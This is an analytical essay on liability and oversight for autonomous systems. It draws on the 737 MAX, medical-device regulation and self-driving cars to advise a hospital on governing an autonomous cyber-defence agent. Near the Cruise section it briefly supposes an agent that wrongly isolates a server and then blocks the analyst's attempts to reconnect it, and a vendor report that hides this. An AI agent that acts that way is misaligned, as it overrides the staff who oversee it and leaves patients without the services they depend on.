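Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors, act only once per high reading, and never push the nose down with more force than the pilots could counter. The FAA also revoked the certificate of a Florida repair company that had worked on Lion Air's faulty sensor. In December 2020, Congress tightened certification, including rules on what manufacturers must disclose and what they may assume about pilots.

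The criminal case concerned deception. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided on pilot training, by hiding that MCAS worked at low speeds. It agreed to pay about $2.5 billion:

- $1.77 billion in compensation to airlines
- $500 million to the victims' families
- $243.6 million as a criminal penalty

The US Justice Department said in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. The department made a new one with Boeing in 2025, and a judge dismissed the case that November despite objections from families. Prosecutors charged only one individual, the former chief technical pilot Mark Forkner, who was acquitted in March 2022. Boeing also paid $200 million, and its former chief executive $1 million, to settle claims that they had misled investors.

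In the civil cases, Boeing accepted liability in 2021 for compensating the families of the people killed on the Ethiopian flight, and it settled most of the claims. In November 2025, a Chicago jury awarded one victim's family more than $28 million.

Boeing bore most of the cost even though the pilots had a means of override, partly because it controlled both the design and the information about it. A vendor that widened its agent's powers in an update and told the hospital only about "improved containment" would be in a similar position. The comparison would help the hospital less if it had received a full warning and raised the autonomy level anyway.

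### EASA's levels for AI in 2026

MCAS followed rules that its programmers had written. Machine learning makes assurance harder, because engineers can't trace each decision to a written requirement. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, addressed this in a March 2024 concept paper that grades AI by how much authority the person keeps.

| EASA level | What the AI does | The person's authority | Nearest autonomy level in the hospital |
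|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | 1 |
| 1B | Helps a person choose what to do | Full | 1 |
| 2A | Carries out actions that a person directs and can check | Full | 2 or 3 |
| 2B | Makes some decisions under supervision | Partial | 3, or 4 with constant monitoring |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and a person can step in after an alert | Limited | 4 |
| 3B | Decides and acts with no person involved | None | None, because level 4 requires a report |

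EASA gives each system one fixed level based on the most it can do, so a manufacturer can't present a powerful system as a mere assistant. The hospital grades each class of action separately, but it could adopt EASA's rule that applicants should assume the higher level when in doubt.

The 2024 paper covered levels 1 and 2, where the person remains accountable, and left level 3 for later because moving authority to the machine raises new questions about who is accountable. EASA said it would at first accept supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, only outside the two most critical development levels, and learning from unlabelled data only in low-criticality uses. The paper covered only models that stay unchanged after approval.

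The draft third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment from June until 12 August, extends the guidance to level 3 and to reinforcement learning. According to a personal essay, *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), the draft would let a separate system take over part of the human overseer's role. It would also let an AI that clearly makes operations safer be developed one level less rigorously, except where a failure would be catastrophic. A vendor whose agent stops more attacks than it causes outages would want to make the same argument, but EASA's exception would rule out less rigorous development for actions where patients could die.

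None of this is binding yet. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025 and had not yet responded to comments on them in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will adapt the rules to particular parts of aviation. In October 2025 the pilots' association AOPA reported that no regulator had yet certified a safety-critical AI for civil aircraft. In a paper for aviation regulators, EASA (2026) warned that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggested asking whether the person could realistically do what is expected of them when things go wrong.

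### What the hospital can borrow

The hospital sorts actions by harm before it sets autonomy levels. Aviation's experience suggests that it should at first rate that harm as if nobody will intervene. If it rated isolating the imaging server as minor because the analyst can reconnect it in two minutes, it would be assuming, as Boeing did, that a person will respond in time. It can lower the rating later if unannounced rehearsals show that she does. It should also rate an action again whenever its scope grows. A settings change alone shouldn't extend permission to isolate one laptop to a whole ward, the way MCAS's limit was raised from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.

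Late and brief intervention works fairly well against ransomware. The hospital could put decoy files on a shared drive and let the agent block changes to the drive for two minutes if something starts encrypting them. Staff could still read their documents while the agent called the analyst. The block would lapse after two minutes unless encryption was still going on. The same approach would fail against theft, because many patients' files would already be gone by the time the agent was sure they were being taken. An attacker also doesn't follow a predictable path as a falling aircraft does, so the agent can only guess when it must act to be useful.

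The rule against relying on one sensor applies to cyber defence with little change. Before taking a high-harm action, the agent should have two independent signals, for example unusual network traffic and files changing on the server itself. If the signals conflict, the agent should ask the analyst. The revised MCAS similarly switches itself off when the readings from its two sensors differ too much.

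### Where the comparison breaks down

The certification figures describe failures that happen by chance, such as ice blocking sensors. An attacker can deliberately cause, on the first night, a combination of failures that would occur by chance once in a billion hours. Aviation faces this problem too. In January 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that forged radio signals could trigger false TCAS advisories, although it thought an attack outside a laboratory unlikely. The hospital can't assume attacks are unlikely, because they are the reason it has an agent. It can use the severity classes, but it shouldn't assign a probability such as "one in 10 million" to an action that an intruder can provoke.

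Aircraft software also changes slowly, and manufacturers assess each change before it flies. A defence agent may receive new detection rules every day and a new model every few months, while the hospital adds computers and moves services between servers. Freezing everything, as EASA's 2024 guidance requires for approved models, would leave the agent unable to recognise new attacks. A compromise is to let detection rules change daily for actions that do little harm. For actions such as isolating the imaging server, the model, its instructions and its permissions would stay fixed until someone had retested the agent with any changes to them.

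Finally, nobody issues a type certificate for a defence agent. In aviation, a regulator must approve a design by issuing this certificate before airlines may fly it. If a fault appears later, the regulator can order changes to every aircraft of the type or ground them all. The hospital has to assess its agent by itself, usually with less information than the vendor has, and may never hear that the same agent disconnected a server at another hospital. Certification didn't prevent either 737 MAX crash, partly because the regulator relied on what Boeing told it. The hospital can rely less on what its vendor says by running its own tests and by requiring the vendor, in the contract, to report the agent's wrongful actions at other customers within days.

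## Compare medical devices: approved automation and the right to sue

The hospital already relies on machines that act on patients without anyone approving each action. An implanted defibrillator can shock a heart within seconds of detecting a dangerous rhythm. Acting on its own in this way puts it at level 4 on the hospital's scale. But a regulator reviewed the evidence on the defibrillator before surgeons could routinely implant it, and doctors have compared its settings in randomised trials.

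### Defibrillators that did better by waiting

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator monitors the heartbeat through wires, called leads, that run into the heart. If it detects a dangerously fast rhythm, it may try a short burst of pacing to interrupt the rhythm before giving a shock. The patient may be unconscious by then, so nobody could approve the treatment in time. But the device can mistake a harmless fast heartbeat for a deadly one and give a needless shock, which is painful and may injure the heart.

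Doctors used to set these devices to act quickly because they believed that waiting risked sudden death, according to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*. In 2012 Moss, Schuger and colleagues published MADIT-RIT, a trial that tested this belief. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients to three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years. In the table, "inappropriate therapy" means pacing or a shock for a rhythm that didn't need it.

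| Setting | Patients | When the device acted | Had inappropriate therapy | Died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 514 | After 2.5 seconds at 170–199 beats a minute, after 1 second at 200 or more | 20% | 34 (6.6%) |
| High-rate | 500 | After 2.5 seconds, but only at 200 or more | 4% | 16 (3.2%) |
| Delayed | 486 | After 60 seconds at 170–199, 12 seconds at 200–249, 2.5 seconds at 250 or more | 5% | 21 (4.3%) |

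Compared with the conventional setting, the high-rate setting cut the risk of a first inappropriate therapy by 79%, and the delayed setting by 76%. The risk of death was 55% lower in the high-rate group and 44% lower in the delayed group, though the latter difference could have been due to chance.

The result on needless treatment is firmer than the result on deaths, since only 71 patients died in the whole trial. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) calls the findings "hypothesis generating" and says they need further study. Other randomised trials have since confirmed that slower settings reduce needless treatment. In an editorial published with the trial, Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic advised doctors to stop favouring quick detection and treatment, according to Cardiovascular Business'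 *AHA*.

Devices on the slower settings also gave less treatment for rhythms that did count as dangerous, and patients did no worse. The American College of Cardiology suggests that many of the slower dangerous rhythms stop by themselves. Some real cyberattacks also stop by themselves, for example because the antivirus program has already deleted the file. The hospital's threshold is calculated as if every real attack causes a loss of D when the agent waits. If the hospital counts the attacks that stop by themselves as losses that quick action would have prevented, it will overestimate D.

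The delayed setting also waited less time when the heart rhythm was faster. A defence agent could similarly act at once if something is encrypting files, but wait a minute for a second clue after an odd login. The comparison is limited, though, because an attacker, unlike a heart, can learn how long the agent waits and try to finish sooner.

### Public defibrillators and immunity from lawsuits

The defibrillators on the walls of stations and gyms are for bystanders. The device analyses the heart rhythm through two pads and allows a shock only if it detects a rhythm that a shock can treat. On most models, the bystander then presses a button to deliver the shock. This arrangement resembles level 2, except that nobody expects the bystander to check the diagnosis.

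Fear of lawsuits could discourage people from using these devices and building owners from buying them. American states therefore passed laws to protect both groups, and Congress filled gaps with the Cardiac Arrest Survival Act of 2000. Under the federal act, a person who uses a defibrillator in an apparent emergency is not liable for resulting harm, except in cases such as gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. The organisation that acquired the device is also protected, unless the harm resulted from its failure to do one of three things:

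- tell the local emergency services where the device is
- maintain and test it
- train the employees who are likely to use it

This is a safe harbour, a rule that protects parties who can show they met stated conditions. It doesn't cover the manufacturer, or a hospital whose staff use the device as part of their work. Public defibrillators became common in the years around these laws, but they were also getting cheaper and simpler, so it's hard to say how much the laws contributed.

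These defibrillators save lives. In the Public Access Defibrillation trial (2004), researchers trained volunteers at nearly 1,000 sites in North America, either in resuscitation alone or in resuscitation with a defibrillator. Thirty people who had cardiac arrests at the sites with defibrillators survived to leave hospital, compared with 15 at the other sites. No volunteer gave an inappropriate shock.

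Immunity does the public little harm here because a person in cardiac arrest will almost certainly die without treatment, so a mistaken attempt to help is unlikely to make things worse. The stroke patient was in no danger from a cyber attack when the agent isolated the imaging server. If the hospital were immune, she would bear the loss herself. A legislature that wanted to copy the bargain could start by granting immunity for blocking known malicious domains, on condition that the organisation keeps its list up to date and gives people a quick way to report a wrongful block.

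### Insulin pumps that work within limits

People with type 1 diabetes need insulin, but an overdose can kill. An automated system has to adjust the dose many times a day. In December 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised one such system, Control-IQ, which is software for an insulin pump made by Tandem Diabetes Care.

A sensor measures the user's glucose every five minutes, and the software raises or lowers the flow of insulin. If the software predicts that glucose will be too high in half an hour, it can add an extra dose, at most once an hour. This dose is 60% of the dose calculated from the user's own settings, up to six units. If the sensor readings stop for 20 minutes, the pump returns to the rates the user set beforehand.

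The software could still help patients within these limits. Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) compared it with an ordinary pump and sensor in a six-month randomised trial of 168 people. Users of the automated system increased their time in the target glucose range from 61% to 71%, while the other group stayed at 59%. No one in either group had severe low blood sugar.

The FDA also sets conditions, called special controls, for pumps that accept commands from separate software. The manufacturer must show through testing that treatment stays safe when the connection drops and when it returns. The pump must also record commands and malfunctions.

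The hospital could copy the partial dose. If a detection rule flags 30 laptops, the agent might isolate the five most suspicious, see whether the traffic from the others changes, and then decide again. The agent also needs a fallback for lost data. If it stops receiving login records for 20 minutes, it shouldn't assume that nobody is logging in. It could hand over to the hospital's scripted rules, which need fewer data sources, and tell the analyst.

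### IDx-DR diagnoses without a doctor

Control-IQ follows a control algorithm, but the FDA has also authorised AI systems that learned from medical images. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness. IDx-DR was the first AI system the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician also interpreting the image.

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Existing clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training. Expert photographers then took wider, more detailed images of the same patients, and a specialist centre graded those images to establish who had the disease. Before the trial, the company locked its software and the researchers agreed their targets with the FDA.

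Of the 819 people with fully analysable results, 198 had more than mild disease. The system detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.2% after statistical adjustment, against a target of 85%. It cleared 90.7% of people with mild or no disease, against a target of 82.5%. It wrongly referred 65 people, so about 73% of its 238 referrals were correct.

Forty participants had no complete grading from the specialist centre. If all of those gradings had counted against the system, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, although the researchers say it would still have passed the trial's statistical test. Abràmoff founded the company that makes IDx-DR, but setting the targets in advance and using outside graders reduced the risk of bias.

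An almost identical version of the AI had scored 97% in the laboratory. Abràmoff and colleagues give several likely reasons for the drop, including that the laboratory experts had judged the same limited images as the AI, so neither could detect damage that the images didn't show. A hospital can make the same mistake if its analysts check the agent's decisions using only the alerts that the agent saw. The hospital should pay for a full forensic examination of a sample of computers, including some that the agent cleared.

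IDx-DR also has a narrow job, which is to determine whether the clinic should refer a patient. An eye specialist examines everyone referred, so a false alarm leads to an unnecessary appointment. When the photographs are too poor, the device gives no diagnosis, as was the case for 33 of 852 people in the trial. A defence agent should likewise be able to report that it lacks the data to decide.

### The maker accepts the liability

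The company that makes IDx-DR, now called Digital Diagnostics, accepts contractual liability in place of the clinicians who use the system. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls this "an innovative but exceptional arrangement". The system's narrow job makes the liability easier to accept, because the company can estimate from its trial how many patients the system will miss. A company would find it much harder to price the risk of an agent that can disconnect anything in three hospitals.

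The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, thinks this arrangement should be normal. In its 2019 policy, it says that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failures and wrong diagnoses, and must accept it, for example by carrying suitable insurance. It also says that whoever requires doctors to use an AI system should be liable for the consequences of that requirement. The AMA's members would benefit from both rules, but the second is a fair way to deal with an organisation that orders its staff to follow a machine and then blames them.

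The hospital could ask its vendor for a similar promise about one class of action. For example, the vendor might pay each time the agent wrongly isolates an office laptop on an agreed list, provided that the hospital keeps the list correct and doesn't change the agent's settings. A refusal would be some evidence that the vendor doubts its own false-alarm figures.

### Approving future updates in advance

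Abràmoff and colleagues' results apply to the locked version they tested. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after approval, reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with machine learning by June 2026, and that manufacturers generally keep them locked. Locking prevents an untested change from harming patients but can keep a known weakness in use.

A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a range of future updates to a device in advance. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their expected effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the updates the plan covers without a new application for each.

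The maker of Fibresolve, an AI system that helps to diagnose a lung disease, has updated it this way, as *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes. The new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original. The developers tested it only on patients whose data they had not used for training, and checked that it was no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

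A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) doesn't cover autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) took a similar position in August 2026. It says planned changes must stay within the software's original purpose, and it expects most revisions of the plan to need fresh authorisation (Al-Faruque, 2026, *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*).

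Few manufacturers use these plans, even though Congress expressly authorised them in 2022. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) describes a study in which 43 of the 794 AI devices the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. The researchers could not identify what deters manufacturers from using them. About 72% of the plans reported all four elements the researchers looked for, including a way of notifying users.

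Experience with regulating medical devices does not yet cover generative AI, the type behind most new defence agents. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market uses it in a regulated way. The FDA published a discussion paper on the subject in August and took comments until 19 October, but its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy.

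The paper rates risk by how autonomously the software acts and how much harm an incorrect output could do, much as the hospital rates its agent. It suggests testing such devices partly the way clinicians are tested, first on knowledge and safe behaviour and then under realistic conditions. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists shadow deployment among possible forms of evidence. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the paper doesn't specify how much evidence each level of risk requires.

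The FDA also asks how device makers can detect and respond to another company's updates to the general-purpose model inside their product. The hospital's vendor has the same problem, so the hospital's contract should require notice of such updates too.

### When approval blocks a lawsuit

In the United States, how a medical device reached the market affects whether an injured patient can sue its manufacturer. The reason is pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Most American injury claims rest on state law, and the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 bar states from imposing device safety requirements that are "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones.

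| Route to market | What the manufacturer has to show | Injury claims under state law |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval, for the highest-risk devices | Evidence that this device is safe and effective | Many blocked |
| De Novo, for new types of lower-risk device | That general and special controls make the risk acceptable | No ruling from the Supreme Court |
| 510(k) clearance | That the device is substantially equivalent to a legal one already on sale | Mostly open |

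In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed a woman's claims to proceed after her pacemaker failed and she needed emergency surgery. The pacemaker had reached the market through the 510(k) route. Crowell & Moring's *US Supreme Court Limits Lawsuits Against Medical Device Manufacturers* explains that this route sets no federal requirements specific to the device, so her claims did not conflict with any. The Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 hours for premarket approval.

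*Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's coronary artery. The catheter had premarket approval, and the Supreme Court ruled eight to one for the manufacturer. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* lists strict liability and negligence in design, testing or labelling among the claims that such approval blocks. A patient can still sue under state law if the manufacturer broke the federal requirements, because state law then adds nothing to them.

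Most AI devices take the lighter 510(k) route, so their makers can still be sued on most claims. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* reports that 510(k) clearances made up 94.6% of the 168 moderate-risk devices with machine learning that the FDA cleared in 2024. IDx-DR went through De Novo, where it is less settled which claims can proceed.

### Is the trade a fair one?

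Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion in the *Riegel* case gives the main argument for the trade. A jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it saved. If it finds the design negligent, the manufacturer may switch to one that would have protected that patient but saves fewer others. The FDA can consider both groups before it approves a device. A manufacturer also cannot easily satisfy both the FDA and juries in 50 states if they require different designs.

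Lawsuits had not worked well before the 1976 law either. The US Supreme Court's opinion in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* (2008) describes the case of the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device linked to serious infections and several deaths. Thousands of people sued, but only after the harm was done, and many observers concluded that the courts could not manage dangerous devices alone.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that Congress had passed the law to protect patients and was unlikely to have removed their right to compensation without saying so plainly. The FDA depends on evidence from the manufacturer and may approve a device before rare faults appear. Patients have little recourse if that evidence was false, because in 2001 the Supreme Court blocked state-law claims that a manufacturer had deceived the agency.

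The history of Sprint Fidelis, a defibrillator lead also made by Medtronic, supports her concern. Some of the leads fractured and produced electrical noise. Defibrillators mistook the noise for a fast heart rhythm and shocked patients who needed no treatment. Medtronic stopped selling the lead in October 2007, after surgeons had implanted more than a quarter of a million. Federal courts relied on *Riegel* to dismiss the patients' claims because the lead had premarket approval. Medtronic agreed in 2010 to pay up to $268 million to settle, without admitting liability, but the patients had little power to demand more.

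Limiting the right to sue over approved products makes most sense when the regulator examines the product closely and keeps checking it, and when injured people have another source of compensation. American device law provides fairly close examination but doesn't guarantee other compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2012) lists a victims' compensation fund among the options for Congress. In the EU, approval doesn't bar a claim under the new product liability directive.

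According to Quimbee's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc*, once a device has premarket approval, its manufacturer also may not make changes that affect safety or effectiveness without the FDA's permission. If a defence agent received a new model every few months, its vendor could not claim immunity based on a review of the first version.

Pre-emption protects the manufacturer but not the doctor or hospital. If a legislature gave vendors of defence agents the same protection, the stroke patient could still sue the hospital, which would then find it harder to recover a share of the damages from the vendor. A hospital asked to support such a law should want a compensation fund in return. It should also check what any certificate is based on, because it would learn much less from a finding that an agent resembles one already on sale than from a trial of that agent.

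### What cyber defence lacks

No published trial of defence agents is comparable to MADIT-RIT, which counted both needless treatment and deaths. A security provider with many customers could run such a trial by randomly assigning some networks to isolate computers at the first alert and others to wait for a second clue. It could then count wrongful isolations, attacks that spread, and hours of lost service.

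Such a trial would need far more networks to compare the spread of serious attacks than to compare wrongful isolations. Suppose that 20% of networks suffer a wrongful isolation in a year with the fast setting and 4% with the slow one, the same proportions as for inappropriate therapy in MADIT-RIT. About 60 networks in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If serious attacks spread on 5% of networks in one group and 2.5% in the other, the trial would need about 900 in each for the same chance. A provider with 200 customers could therefore learn which setting causes fewer wrongful isolations, but probably not which stops more serious attacks. To find that out, several providers would have to pool their results, and repeat the trial when attackers change their methods.

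A defence agent that guards a hospital's network is not normally a medical device, because its purpose is not to diagnose or treat anyone. The FDA would therefore not review it, even though the agent can harm a patient by isolating the imaging server, just as a faulty scanner can.

American device manufacturers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have caused a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals must report too. No such system covers defence agents as a product. Security laws may require a hospital to report a severe outage, but a wrongful isolation that the analyst reverses in five minutes will usually go unreported.

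The FDA's reporting system has gaps that a new one for defence agents should avoid. *AEGIS* points out that a gradual loss of accuracy doesn't count as a reportable event, so the database misses it. The reports also don't give a failure rate, because they don't show how often people used the device. Ten wrongful isolations would be a far worse record for an agent that had carried out 20 isolations than for one that had carried out 10,000. Vendors should therefore report every isolation their agents carry out and how many proved wrong.

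## Compare road vehicles, industrial shutdown systems and missile defence

A vendor that does not disclose its agent's mistakes at other hospitals risks little today beyond a contract dispute. Britain has passed a law on self-driving cars that will make it a crime for a company to hide safety information from the regulator. The law also sets out in advance who is responsible for the driving when nobody in the car is driving. Industrial plants have long experience of estimating what false alarms cost, and missile crews have to decide within seconds while an enemy tries to deceive them.

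### Responsibility moves with control

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car passes the self-driving test if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road ready to step in. The government judges this for particular places and conditions, so a car might pass on a dry motorway but fail in a city centre. The authorisation must list those places and conditions, which are the car's operating envelope.

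Parliament also has to approve a statement of safety principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and for safer roads overall. *Automated Vehicles*, the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's overview of the 2022 proposals behind the Act, describes a disagreement over how high to set the standard. Some people wanted to allow cars only slightly safer than human drivers, because this would save lives early and the technology would improve with use. Others thought the public would not accept a machine that drove in ways for which a human driver would be prosecuted. The commissions called this a political question and left it to ministers.

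A hospital testing an agent must also choose which human analyst to compare it with. The agent could easily beat an exhausted analyst with 40 alerts in her queue, so the hospital should compare it with a careful analyst who has time to examine each alert.

Each authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually its manufacturer or software developer. This company must have a good reputation and enough money, and must make sure the car continues to pass the test. The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge" and cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, for example if it speeds or runs a red light.

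The car can signal the user-in-charge to take over, but the signal must be noticeable and allow enough time, and the car must drive safely meanwhile. It must also deal safely with the person not responding. The immunity normally ends when the time runs out, but it continues if an offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with the lack of response. It doesn't protect someone who tampers with the car to make it drive itself outside its authorised conditions.

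By that standard, the hospital's timings show that five minutes' notice before isolating the imaging server is too short. The agent would also need a safe fallback if the analyst doesn't respond, such as cutting only the server's internet connection and continuing to call her.

The hospital could adopt the immunity as a staff policy. It would promise not to discipline an analyst for what the agent does within its operating envelope, unless she changed the settings to get around a limit.

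### The victim's claim comes first

The immunity covers only criminal offences. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer compensate the victim when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then recover the money from anyone else who is liable to the victim, such as the manufacturer.

An insurance policy can exclude the insured person's own injuries if they result from forbidden software changes, or from failing to install updates that the person should have known were critical to safety. The insurer still has to pay anyone else who is injured, but can then seek the money from the insured person responsible.

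A similar law for defence agents would help the stroke patient, because the hospital's insurer would pay her before arguing with the vendor about the agent's settings. She would still have to show that the delayed scan caused her disability, which was the weakest part of her negligence claim.

### How much of the British Act is in force

The provisions on self-driving entities and immunity were not yet in force in June 2026, and the government cannot authorise any car until Parliament approves the safety principles. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), the minister Simon Lightwood said he would put the principles before Parliament in 2027. The technology trade association techUK says in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026) that a consultation on the rest of the framework should begin around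 the end of 2026. The government aims to bring the Act into effect in 2027, according to its *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme*.

Some smaller parts have started earlier:

- Since 1 January 2026, the offence of tampering with a vehicle has covered self-driving equipment and software.
- Most of the rules on permits for driverless passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* (2026). The first pilot permits will last about 12 to 18 months.
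- Restrictions on marketing vehicles as self-driving start on 7 January 2027, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026).

London could become the first European city with driverless passenger services. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) says that operators base their safety claims on results from American cities, and questions whether they will carry over to London's streets. A hospital should have the same doubt about a cyber-defence agent that a vendor has tested only at banks.

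So far, then, the Act is evidence of how a legislature chose to divide responsibility. Nobody yet knows whether the division works.

### Benavides v. Tesla: driver and maker share the blame

The British scheme depends on clearly distinguishing a car that drives itself from one that only helps the driver. In the American case of *Benavides v. Tesla*, the driver was supposed to supervise, but the jury still partly blamed the manufacturer.

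On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV (Insurance Journal, 2026). Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, was standing beside the SUV with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was severely injured.

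In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury valued the harm at $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate anyone.

Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The dead woman's estate and Angulo argue that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety, and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla blames only McGee's recklessness. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia support Tesla, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the court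 doesn't throw out the verdict, they want it to cap punitive damages at three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million if the court counts only Tesla's share of those.

The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver mainly responsible. Tesla could still deserve punishment for its own third of the fault, but only if it behaved badly enough, and the appeal court may decide that it did not. Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict on 9 November 2026, as Curley (2026) reports in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, and no ruling seems to have followed.

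If the verdict stands, a vendor could not assume that an approval step puts all the blame on whoever approves. Suppose the hospital's vendor advertises an agent that "runs your night shift", but its manual says an analyst must check every isolation. If the analyst doesn't check one, a court might well consider the advertisement when deciding why.

The two countries also differ in what the victim receives. In Florida, each defendant generally pays only its own share of the compensatory damages, so a victim can lose two thirds of her damages if the driver can't pay. Under the British Act of 2018, the insurer pays the victim first and then has to recover the shares from the others who are liable.

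### Cruise: a safety manoeuvre that dragged a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked hard but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it.

The taxi's software mistook the collision for a side impact. It was designed to respond to side impacts by moving the car out of traffic so that nobody else would run into it. The taxi therefore drove on towards the kerb, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with severe injuries. Engineers Cruise hired to investigate concluded that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

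Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but it was disastrous here because the software chose it just after an accident, when its picture of the surroundings was wrong. A defence agent's fallback could have the same flaw. Suppose the hospital tells the agent to isolate any ward whose security logs stop arriving, in case an intruder has switched them off. Then a water leak stops the log server, and the agent disconnects every ward in three hospitals. Handing over to the scripted rules, the fallback modelled on the insulin pump, would have kept the wards connected.

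Cruise's senior staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, when they met regulators. They played a video of the crash but did not mention the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate said a poor internet connection interrupted the video in at least some of the meetings. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, but did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. Cruise's first written reports to the federal road safety agency also left out the dragging.

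California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it said that the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise then stopped driverless operations across the United States, recalled 950 cars, lost its chief executive and laid off about a quarter of its staff. The penalties were small by comparison:

- $112,500 to California's utilities regulator
- $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency
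- $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of submitting a false report

General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. GM cited the cost and growing competition, so the crash and its aftermath may not have been decisive. Even so, losing the permits harmed Cruise far more than the fines did.

The British Act would make this kind of silence a crime by the company. A self-driving entity that gives false safety information, or fails to give information it owes, can be fined, and individuals can go to prison for up to five years. The maximum rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of the kind of accident that then kills or seriously injures someone. The company may have to nominate a person to answer for the information, and that person is also guilty unless they can prove they took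 all reasonable precautions.

The hospital can't make anything a crime by contract, but it can require the vendor to name such a person. It should also ask for the full sequence of events after each mistake. A report that said "agent isolated one server in error" would be true but useless if the agent had then blocked the analyst's attempts to reconnect the server.

### Safety integrity levels

Automatic systems have been able to shut down chemical plants and refineries without human approval for decades. If the pressure in a tank rises too far, sensors detect it and a controller triggers a valve to close. The sensors, controller and valve together perform one safety function.

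International standards grade each function by its safety integrity level, or SIL, according to how often it may fail when the plant needs it. These are the levels for functions that the plant needs less than about once a year:

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Dangerous events it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 | At least 90% |
| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 | At least 99% |
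| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | At least 99.9% |
| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 | At least 99.99% |

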